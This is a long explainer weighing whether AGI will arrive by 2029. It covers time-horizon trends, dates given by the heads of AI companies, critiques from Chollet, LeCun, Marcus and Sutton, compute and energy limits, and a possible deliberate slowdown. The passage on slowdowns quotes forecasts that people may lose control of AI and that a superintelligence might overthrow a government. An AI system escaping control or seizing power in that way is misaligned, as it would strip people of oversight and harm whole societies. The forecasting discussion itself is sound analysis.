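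A gap of this size would weaken the case for 2029 only modestly if it stayed constant. It amounts to a little over five doublings, or less than two years of progress at the four-month rate. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, doubling every four months would give an 80% horizon of about 190 hours by the end of 2029, still more than a working month. Doubling every seven months would give only 11.5 hours. Stronger evidence against a 2029 date than the gap itself is Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

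Naam also discusses some replies to his article. The index he used to extend METR's chart to newer models may be unsuitable, and Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, may be well ahead of the other two companies. Some of the tasks employees give to AI may also be impossible, which could badly distort an 80% horizon. If more than a fifth of even the short tasks were impossible, a perfect model would never reach 80%. The data also covers only four months at one company, while METR's covers seven years. But it comes from real work, and the people who expect AGI by 2029 need their trend to hold there too.

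### The dates that company leaders give

Most heads of the leading AI companies give dates before the end of 2029, but for different milestones. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years, or between October 2028 and October 2029. Earlier that year he had said three to five years. He told The Wall Street Journal that he was "updating nearer and nearer" (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

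Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is an unusually demanding standard. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Hardly any human could pass this test, and a machine could replace most office workers while falling far short of passing it.

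Amodei said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which means between January 2027 and January 2028. This standard is high, but each "almost" leaves room for argument. An AI could meet it while some specialists were still better at their own work, but that AI would not meet Kurzweil's recent definition.

The clearest dates Sam Altman has given recently are for automating AI research. In October 2025 he announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has met the first goal by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.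 Neither goal is AGI, which OpenAI's charter describes as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The planned researcher would still work under human supervision. If OpenAI builds it on time, 21 months will remain before the end of 2029.

All three men benefit from predicting early dates. A company that seems close to AGI finds it easier to raise money, hire researchers and justify spending on data centres. Hassabis depends least on outside investors, since Google pays for his laboratory, but Google sells AI too. 80,000 Hours still gives the leaders' views some weight, because they know most about the next generation of systems. It thinks they are probably too optimistic, though perhaps by only a few years. An error of a few years would be small in most forecasts, but Hassabis's window ends in October 2029, so a delay of three months would move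 that end date past Kurzweil's deadline.

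## The case that language models do not lead to general intelligence

Extending a trend to 2029 helps forecast human-level AI only if the trend leads there. Several prominent researchers think it doesn't, because language models lack something that scaling alone won't provide. François Chollet thinks the models are highly skilled but poor at acquiring new skills. Yann LeCun thinks they don't understand the physical world. Gary Marcus says they fail on cases too unlike their training data, and Richard Sutton says they can't learn from their own experience. All four accept that the models are useful.

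Most of these arguments began as criticisms of networks that only predict text. Developers have since added reinforcement learning and tools, which has weakened some of the arguments more than others.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet created Keras, a popular toolkit for programming neural networks, and the ARC-AGI tests, whose puzzles are meant to be new to whoever attempts them. He thinks of intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Suppose two students score 90% in an exam. One has memorised the answers to thousands of past questions, and the other has read the textbook once. They have the same skill, but the second is probably more intelligent.

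His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* turns this into a formal definition. Without the terms that weight different tasks and ways of training, it is roughly

intelligence = average over many tasks of [generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalization difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the relevant information it has received since. Chollet defines all three using the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would perform the task. Nobody can calculate these lengths in general, so the definition is more useful for designing tests than for scoring machines.

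On this definition, a high score does not necessarily indicate high intelligence, because a developer can raise the score with more training data. Training on similar problems makes the test less novel and increases the experience in the denominator. Chollet argues in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* that the field's focus on ever-larger models blurred the difference between memorised skill and general intelligence.

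If he is right, a model with far more pretraining (the text-prediction stage) than its predecessor should be little better at truly unfamiliar tasks, even if it scores much higher on familiar ones. People who expect scaling to be enough would disagree. Chollet (2025) wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

One reply is that learning efficiency may not matter much if developers can train a model on nearly every kind of office work, at least for jobs that don't keep changing. Another is that a human trainee who learns quickly also draws on twenty years of life and whatever evolution built in. Chollet's formula accounts for this by counting priors, but it is hard to measure how much of what a person needs for a job like accounting is innate.

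Chollet has changed his mind about part of this. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did far better on his first ARC-AGI test than earlier models. In a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, he called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way GPT models never had. According to The Decoder, he now describes 2024 as the start of a shift to "test-time adaptation", in which a system adjusts itself to a problem while working on it.

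His original criticism therefore applies mainly to pretraining. His claim about today's reasoning systems is weaker. He says they adapt less efficiently than people, especially when they have to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its rules. He expects further progress from combining neural networks, which recognize patterns quickly, with symbolic reasoning for structured problems. A developer could add symbolic reasoning to a language model without abandoning the model.

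### Text and the physical world

LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. He left Meta after twelve years as its chief AI scientist and founded AMI Labs to build an alternative to language models, raising a reported $1 billion (Dina (2026), *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In April 2026, he told an audience at Brown University that the industry is counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and that this is "complete BS" (Brown University (2026)).

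Yann LeCun often compares a language model's training data with what a small child sees. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports the figures he uses. The public internet holds 20 to 30 trillion tokens of text, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second.

Text: 30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

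Sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The child has taken in slightly more data through sight alone than the model got from nearly all public text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

Text surely leaves out most of what people know about the world, but LeCun's comparison of bytes is weak support for that claim. One second of vision mostly repeats the second before, while a page of a physics textbook condenses centuries of work. Children who are blind from birth miss nearly all of the 115 terabytes of visual data he counts, and they still grow up intelligent. They do move about and handle things, so their case is stronger evidence against his comparison than against his view that a mind needs contact with the physical world. Developers also now train models on more than text. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's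 shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that LeCun accepts that current models capture knowledge from images and video, but thinks they still lack a reliable grasp of cause and effect.

His alternative is a world model, a system that predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A planner can use these predictions to compare many actions and choose the one that leads closest to its goal. AMI Labs' design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, because most visual detail is unpredictable and irrelevant. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes an early result in which a JEPA model's prediction error rises sharply when objects in a video break basic laws of physics.

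LeCun points out that no robot can do the chores a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere a person could (Level 5). He told a Paris audience that language models are "completely useless, essentially" on signals such as industrial sensor data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. These are good reasons to doubt that machines will soon do every physical job, as HLMI and FAOL require, but much weaker reasons to doubt AGI, which needs only cognitive work.

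LeCun applies the argument to software as well as robots. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that a system acting in "the real world or the digital world" must be able to predict the consequences of its actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). This applies to both text prediction and today's agents. It implies that agents won't become dependable at long jobs on a computer without a new kind of model, which people who expect AGI from language models deny.

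They can reply that an agent often doesn't need to predict the result of an action, because it can try the action and look. A coding agent can edit a copy of a program, run the tests and undo the change. This works less well when a step could do harm or can't be undone, such as sending a client an email or deleting the only copy of a database. Language models also make some predictions about the results of such steps, because they were trained on many accounts of what happened to people who took them. LeCun's argument from principle doesn't settle whether those predictions are good enough, which has to be tested.

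At the same event, LeCun said that AI merely replays accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He thinks language models do well in those fields because the sequences are predictable. But software and mathematics make up a good part of AI research, so language models could help build whatever replaces them.

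### Do errors compound?

LeCun's other well-known argument concerns the way a language model writes, one token after another. Let *e* be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If a wrong turn is final, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

When *e* is 1% and *n* is 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 1,000 tokens it is about 0.004%. LeCun wrote in his original post, which 基素 copies in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that training can make *e* smaller but can't eliminate the problem. In his slides from September 2025, he still describes it as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

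The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every token has the same chance of error, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun's slides state the independence assumption and that he called it a strong one in a 2024 interview.

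The assumption about recovery matters most. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a model in which an answer is either on track or off track, and an answer that is off track has some chance *r* of recovering at each step. The chance of being on track eventually settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*). The table shows the effect of allowing recovery.

| Chance of going wrong per token | Chance of recovering per token | On track after 100 tokens | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
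|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 1% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

If a language model cannot recover from its errors, reducing them tenfold only allows answers ten times as long. If it has even a modest chance of recovering, the length of the answer almost stops mattering. The numbers are illustrative, and Miranda proposes the comparison without reporting results.

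In a discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a commenter pointed out that a model reasoning step by step can notice and correct a wrong answer, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Reinforcement learning rewards this habit whenever it leads to more right answers. Tools also help, because a failed test or a rejected proof reveals errors the agent hadn't noticed.

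In *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues dispute the assumption that all tokens are equally likely to be wrong. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, and suggest that errors on these key tokens determine whether an answer is right. Concentrating the risk in fewer tokens does little by itself to make a correct answer more likely. If 100 tokens contain one error on average, and all the risk falls on nine key tokens, each has an 11% chance of being wrong. The chance of no error is then about 35%, slightly lower than if all 100 tokens were equally risky. The argument works only if longer answers contain proportionally fewer key tokens. They think this is so because even a book-length argument may depend on a limited number of decisions, but they haven't fitted their formula to data.

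Majority voting gives them better evidence. When a model answered the same school mathematics problems several times and a program took the most common answer, the score rose by 17.9 points. The right attempts agreed with each other, while the wrong ones had made mistakes in different places. Voting doesn't help when the model lacks a fact, because then every attempt fails in the same way.

Dependence between errors can also make the problem worse than LeCun's formula implies, because a mistake left in the text becomes part of the input for everything after it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model in which each error raises the chance of another, so the error rate grows exponentially, but this model is not fitted to data either. Models also differ in how well they find their own mistakes. In the experiments of *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*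 (2026), GPT-3.5 and a version of Claude corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did, perhaps because a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to spot. These models are old and had no outside checks.

LeCun's formula is a fair description of a model that never checks its output, but a poor one of an agent that can test its work. If an agent outputs 100,000 tokens on a job and succeeds half the time, the formula implies a fatal error about once in 144,000 tokens. LeCun could reply that the error rate *e* has become very small, but then the formula gives no reason to expect failure at the lengths that matter for most work. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) presents a more formal version of the argument, but it has the same weakness because it also assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

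### New cases and explicit symbols

Marcus has made his main argument since 1998, when he illustrated it with an experiment. He trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. It learned to copy even numbers it had never seen but failed on odd ones. Even binary numbers all end in 0, so the network had learned that the last digit is always 0. Given 1111, it would output 1110.

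A person shown the same examples would probably see the rule "output whatever you are given". Marcus thinks a machine needs to represent such rules explicitly, with symbols that can stand for anything, including things it has never met. Otherwise it only approximates the rule near its training examples. In an interview with Communications of the ACM he said that language models approximate how people use language extremely well, but that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function". In 2025 he was still making the same argument about networks and their training distribution, in Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*

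A believer in language models would argue that larger networks, trained on more varied data, will stop failing this way. The small network's training did not favor the general rule, because "copy everything but the last digit and write 0" fitted all the examples equally well. More varied examples would have ruled out that shortcut. Training a language model on a large share of everything people have written may rule out similar shortcuts, although nobody can list the ones that the data still allows.

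Today's agents can also use explicit symbols. A model that has trouble multiplying long numbers can write a one-line program to do it, which works even for numbers nobody has ever multiplied. Marcus thinks this supports his view. In 2026 he said that pure language models would not reach AGI without symbolic techniques, and that AI companies had quietly begun to adopt them, for instance in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code (Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*). According to YesPress' *Gary Marcus*, he has called Claude Code "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM".

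This makes his position harder to test. If an agent built around a language model reached AGI by writing and running programs, Marcus could say he was right about symbols, and the AI companies could say they were right about language models. They would still disagree about whether the network can reliably choose the right program in an unfamiliar situation, since no symbolic tool makes that choice for it. Marcus's record on this question is mixed, as his dismissal of Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics showed.

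### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, called language models the wrong place to start in a September 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*). Many people cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) in favour of scaling up these models. In it, he argues that general methods which benefit from more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge.

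Sutton argues that a language model learns what a person would say in some situation, not what would happen if it acted. In his view, it has no goal in the world, so nothing makes one output better than another, and its weights stay the same when something unexpected happens. An animal keeps learning throughout its life by acting and adjusting to the results. Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence, with language as "a small veneer on the surface".

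Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that reinforcement learning already gives language models goals, since a model that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely has the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton answered that mathematics is different, because the system can work out the consequences of each step from known rules but has to discover the consequences of acting in the world. He therefore accepts that these models can have goals, at least in mathematics, so his complaint that they have none applies mainly to text prediction.

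Sutton's complaint that language models stop learning applies to today's systems too. In 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any mind or simulator that nobody can teach a system everything in advance. They call this the big world hypothesis, and conclude that a system has to learn about its own clients, machines and colleagues as it meets them. For the same reason, Sutton thinks training models on artificial data is "a big mistake". Javed adds that human experts have to decide which artificial data is any good, so progress depends on how many experts a company can hire.

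Sonya Huang of Sequoia replied that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed said engineers had to keep correcting those simulations against the real world, and asked why the agent shouldn't do that itself. This is a fair question, but people may not have to do the correcting now that AI writes a lot of software.

Believers in language models mostly agree that learning on the job would be valuable, but they disagree with Sutton about where it has to happen. Patel noted that a model can already change its approach within one problem when the first isn't working, and *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that a whole system, such as a model together with its notes, can learn continually even if the model itself doesn't. Javed accepts that extra context changes what a model does, but he doesn't think it can fully replace changing the weights.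 He thinks a system can't form the new concepts that a really new kind of problem requires unless its weights change.

Developers can't just keep training a model while people use it, because updating the whole network after every new example makes it lose much of what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Companies avoid it by collecting data from many users and training on it in large batches, as the coding company Cursor did with its autocomplete model, but a single customer can't teach the model much that way. Sutton says the problem is "totally curable". His remedy gives each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and regularly adds new random units that the network can use to build new concepts. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods, because the model has to learn how to learn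 during training.

Sutton predicts that agents that learn from experience will eventually overtake language models, and that starting from a language model will turn out to be a handicap. His opponents reject the second prediction, and his support for it is mostly historical. He concedes that there is "never any reason" why starting from human knowledge has to be bad, but says that in practice it always has been. The history of chess and Go supports him. But reinforcement learning has worked far better on language models than on networks that start from nothing, at least for programming and mathematics, because a model already trained on human text gets some answers right and can learn from those successes.

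### Whether something is missing, and whether AGI is near

These critics agree that language models alone won't suffice, and 76% of respondents in the AAAI survey likewise doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The critics disagree about what is missing. Marcus wants to add explicit symbols, while Sutton thinks that learning and search have "totally won" against symbolic methods. Sutton builds everything on reinforcement learning, which LeCun criticises in his slides for needing "insane amounts of trials". Their agreement is some evidence that something is missing, but each of them also gives reason to doubt at least one of the others' remedies.

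Not all of these critics think AGI is far away. Sutton estimates that language is 20% or a quarter of intelligence, yet he says his goal of a mind that keeps learning is "within reach", and he hopes for much better continual learning "in the next couple years". In autumn 2025, Marcus wrote that AGI is not imminent and that language models are "not the royal road" to it (*Game over. AGI is not imminent*). The second claim implies the first only if the missing piece will also take a long time to find. By that December he was calling language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025).

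How long human-level AI takes probably depends on whether the missing piece can be added to a language model or has to replace it. Additions can be quick. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and by December Chollet had seen the kind of adaptation he thought GPT models lacked. A replacement would take longer, because Javed expects results from a new approach to get worse before they get better, and he thinks the big laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that. The network design behind today's language models was published in 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared, while a replacement published tomorrow would have three years before 2029.

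The chance of AGI by the end of 2029 depends on whether language models lack something important, as an example with invented numbers shows. A forecaster might put that chance at 50% if nothing important is missing, and at 10% if something is, because researchers would first have to find it. If the forecaster thinks it 60% likely that something is missing, the overall chance is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. Becoming certain that something is missing would lower it to 10%, though becoming certain that a quick addition would be enough could raise it again.

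## The case that the present path works but takes longer than 2029

Many people who expect AGI after 2029 think developers can overcome language models' weaknesses with methods much like today's, but that doing so will take more than three years. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away, because the problems were "tractable, but they're still difficult". *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. He also sees about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. LEAP's experts are more cautious, with a median year of 2050.

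A delay of a year or two would push human-level AI past Kurzweil's date, so the size of each obstacle matters as well as its existence.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent over a hundred hours trying to make language models useful to his show. He had them tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and write essays with him. Patel (2025) rated them five out of ten at this work, although short text-in, text-out tasks should suit them perfectly. His main complaint was that they never got better. A model starts each session with the abilities it had at the start of the last one, so it doesn't improve from month to month as a human editor does by noticing what the audience likes.

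He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No one would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. Models picked up his taste within a session, after he had rewritten a few of their paragraphs, but lost it when the session ended. Automatic summaries helped only a little. The coding agent Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary had left out the reason for it.

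Patel concluded that if AI had stopped improving in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2032, about three years after Kurzweil's date, AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this money is wasted if models will soon learn such things for themselves, and that AGI is not close if they won't. But a company might reasonably pay for a stopgap that helps it sell products this year, even if it expects something better next year.

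The newsletter Interconnects replied to Patel that longer contexts and smarter retrieval of past information would soon look indistinguishable from continual learning. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he considered both differences of degree that were already shrinking. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project agreed with much of Patel's argument but put the even-odds date at the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then.

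Patel has since moved close to Kokotajlo's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He still thinks models can't learn on the job. GPT-6, he writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He changed his mind because computers can check many of the results in AI research. He therefore expects models to become good at that research first, and then to find a way to learn on the job. Anyone who doubts that AI research will speed up this much can still accept his original argument, and perhaps his original date.

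### Work that is slow or hard to mark

Reinforcement learning needs a mark for each attempt, and on long tasks the marks come slowly. In his 2025 essay, Patel pointed out that an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job right. One copy of a model practising five-minute tasks around the clock gets 288 marks a day. On two-hour tasks it gets 12, and on 40-hour tasks about four a week. Developers can make up for this by running more copies, but that takes more computing power. If they lengthened their training tasks tenfold a year, as fast as METR's time horizon has been growing, while increasing training compute only fivefold, the number of marks would halve every year.

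Using a computer is also harder for a model to learn than writing, because the internet has far less data on people using office software than it has text. Even ideas that seem simple in hindsight can take a long time to get working. Rewarding a model for correct answers in mathematics and code is a fairly obvious idea, but OpenAI released its first reasoning model eighteen months after GPT-4. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices.

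Developers hoped that training on mathematics and code would carry over to work with no clear right answer. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how people excited by the first reasoning models moved their dates later during 2025 as that hope faded. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours still counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting (Wiblin (2026)). The size of the gap in years is uncertain, partly because it depends on how fast horizons double. The 33-fold gap that Naam found at OpenAI would be less than two years of progress if horizons double every four months, and almost three years if they double every seven.

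Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, thinks that before a model can improve on a measure, someone has to turn a vague goal into a measure that the model can't cheat on. She calls this "most of the game of making AGI". Patel replies that general ability is easy to measure in many ways, such as by how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Methods developed for one task can also work on others. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at almost everything.

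That is a decent reply about learning methods, but a video editor also needs thousands of small judgments about what works. A better learning method doesn't supply those unless it lets a model learn them from a few weeks of ordinary feedback from an employer, which brings the argument back to learning on the job.

### Money, chips, power and data

The trend towards 2029 depends on computing power continuing to multiply, which is getting expensive. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. If OpenAI's spending kept tripling each year, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029, or roughly 4% of the present American economy. Anthropic's compute spending is growing even faster, quadrupling each year (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*).

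Power is also a constraint. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year, while chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Together, these let the largest site's computing capacity grow about 3.2-fold a year. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so developers would have to train for longer or spread each run over several sites to keep up that pace.

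So far this looks like a gentle slowdown. Epoch AI expects computing capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold over another year. Its 2024 analysis, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, examined power, chips, data and latency (delays that limit the speed of a training run). It found that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times what GPT-4 took, would probably be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also finds continued growth feasible, and lists a change of mood among investors, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of a slowdown. In November 2026 Epoch AI still expected the trends to continue through 2030.

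*Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that repeating the scaling of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

The effect on the date depends heavily on how far away AGI is. The table starts in December 2026, with effective compute growing at its full rate of 15-fold a year (fivefold from computing power multiplied by threefold from better methods). The middle column applies if three more years at that rate would produce AGI, and the last column applies if it would take six. "Slows" means that the same growth takes three and a half times as long.

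| What happens to growth | If three years at the full rate are enough | If it takes six |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at the full rate | End of 2029 | End of 2032 |
| Computing power grows 2.5-fold a year from now on | End of 2030 | End of 2034 |
| Computing power slows after 2028, methods don't | Autumn 2030 | End of 2035 |
| Both slow after 2028 | Mid-2032 | End of 2042 |

The last row is plausible because researchers need computing power to test new methods. A shortage that begins in 2029 would delay AGI only slightly if it was already close, but by a decade if it wasn't. This is why Patel wrote in 2025 that AGI comes "this decade or bust", though he only meant that the chance per year would fall sharply after 2030. The slowdown also gives people with late median forecasts a reason to take 2029 seriously, since progress is fastest in the years before it.

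An investment crash might delay AI progress less than one would expect. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* estimates that a crash could leave models in 2031 with as little as a third of the computing power they would otherwise have. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a threefold shortfall is a delay of eight months, and at 2.5-fold growth it is fourteen. Either delay would still be enough to push human-level AI past 2029 if it would otherwise have arrived just in time.

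The same post predicts that training text will run short even at 2026 levels of compute, and that the shortage will be much worse by 2028–2030. The best evidence against this is a comparison of datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026, which Patel commissioned from Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it more cleverly and generated more of it artificially. The supply of useful text is therefore not fixed, although nobody knows how far these techniques can increase it.

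### What LEAP's slow forecasters say

LEAP's panelists gave many of the same reasons when they explained their forecasts in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* quotes one who expected energy to be "the chief bottleneck to AI progress". Others pointed to the cost of computing power and the need for better training data. A common view was that even moderate progress by 2030 would require a massive shift away from present methods, and that such a shift was unlikely to come soon. The average expert predicted that 28% of the panel would choose the slow scenario as the best description of 2030, slightly more than the 23% for the rapid one.

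Some of these explanations look weaker now. People who forecast low scores on the FrontierMath benchmark often said that the fastest progress was over and scores were leveling off. The top score was 29% at the time and reached 94% a year later. One panelist who doubted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem cited the president of the institute that awards the prize, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

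The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 also look slow. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would manage eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Even if the 1.5-hour horizon the panel started from doubled only every seven months, it would pass eight hours in September 2027. This doesn't refute the point about energy, but it suggests that many panelists expected obstacles to slow progress sooner than they have.

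### Inventing AI and adopting it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world slowly because new methods take time to become products and spread. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates four things that people often treat as one. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, one company trains a better language model, another builds a legal research tool on it, and then somebody has to persuade law firms to use the tool.

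The later stages can take decades. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55% more radiologists since Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them.

Only invention bears directly on whether AGI, HLMI or FAOL exists. Innovation matters for some definitions, since LEAP's version of AGI has to be a commercial product, and a model may need a lot of engineering around it before it can do a whole job. Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products" in his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*. Epoch AI tried six models on its own work in November, and none met its standard for an employee. Adoption and diffusion determine how AGI affects jobs and economic growth. Slow diffusion is therefore a strong objection to Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that almost nobody would work in farming or transport in 2029,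 but a weak objection to his claim that machines will match human thinking by then.

Adoption can still affect invention indirectly. Customers' payments help fund the next data centre, and their use of a product shows developers where it fails, so slow adoption would probably delay AGI somewhat. Invention can also affect adoption. Patel argued in 2025 that an AI able to learn on the job would spread quickly, because firms could bring it in much as they hire a new employee, and every copy could share what the others had learned. Hospitals and courts would presumably adopt it later than most.

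### Right direction, wrong speed

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams defends a similar scepticism without denying what AI can already do. He divides the short-timeline view into three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world almost at once. He accepts the direction of all three but doubts their speed and scale. One of his reasons is that "crazy things rarely happen", so a prediction of the largest and fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence.

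He concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and he thinks the record on capabilities favours the people he is criticising. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025.

His low starting probability also applies mostly to his third prediction. A century of technological progress in a decade would be unprecedented, but a machine that does office work as well as a good professional would continue a trend he accepts. Someone could share all his doubts about superintelligence and still think AGI by 2029 fairly likely.

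### A deliberate slowdown

Governments or companies could also delay AGI on purpose, and many of the shortest forecasts leave this out. Kokotajlo told Patel that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence strong enough to overthrow a government within a year, "absent any slowing down" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

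Christiano and Kokotajlo both hope their forecasts turn out to be wrong. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until security and alignment have caught up. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions that Kokotajlo's group has published a plan called *AI 2040* and proposals for regulating the pace of American AI development. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had two endings, called "race" and "slowdown" (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

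If a forecast assumes that nobody slows AI development, its probability has to be lowered to account for the chance that somebody does. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2029 a 40% chance if nobody slows it down, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown serious enough to prevent it. If the two are unrelated, the overall chance is 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. But they probably are related, because governments are most likely to step in when AI is improving alarmingly fast. If the chance of a slowdown is 50% in the cases where AGI would otherwise arrive by 2029, the overall chance falls to 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%.

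The main arguments against counting on a slowdown are that three years is a short time to pass a law, let alone agree a treaty, and that a company or country that stops alone may be overtaken. Kokotajlo and Erdil both think that a global agreement may be necessary and that American hostility towards China makes one harder to reach, but Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. A pause might also delay progress by less than its own length. If it covered algorithms but not construction, companies would end it with more computing power than they had at the start and could make up some of the lost time. Still, even a six-month pause would push any system otherwise due in the second half of 2029 past the deadline.

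## Whether language models can handle what is new to them

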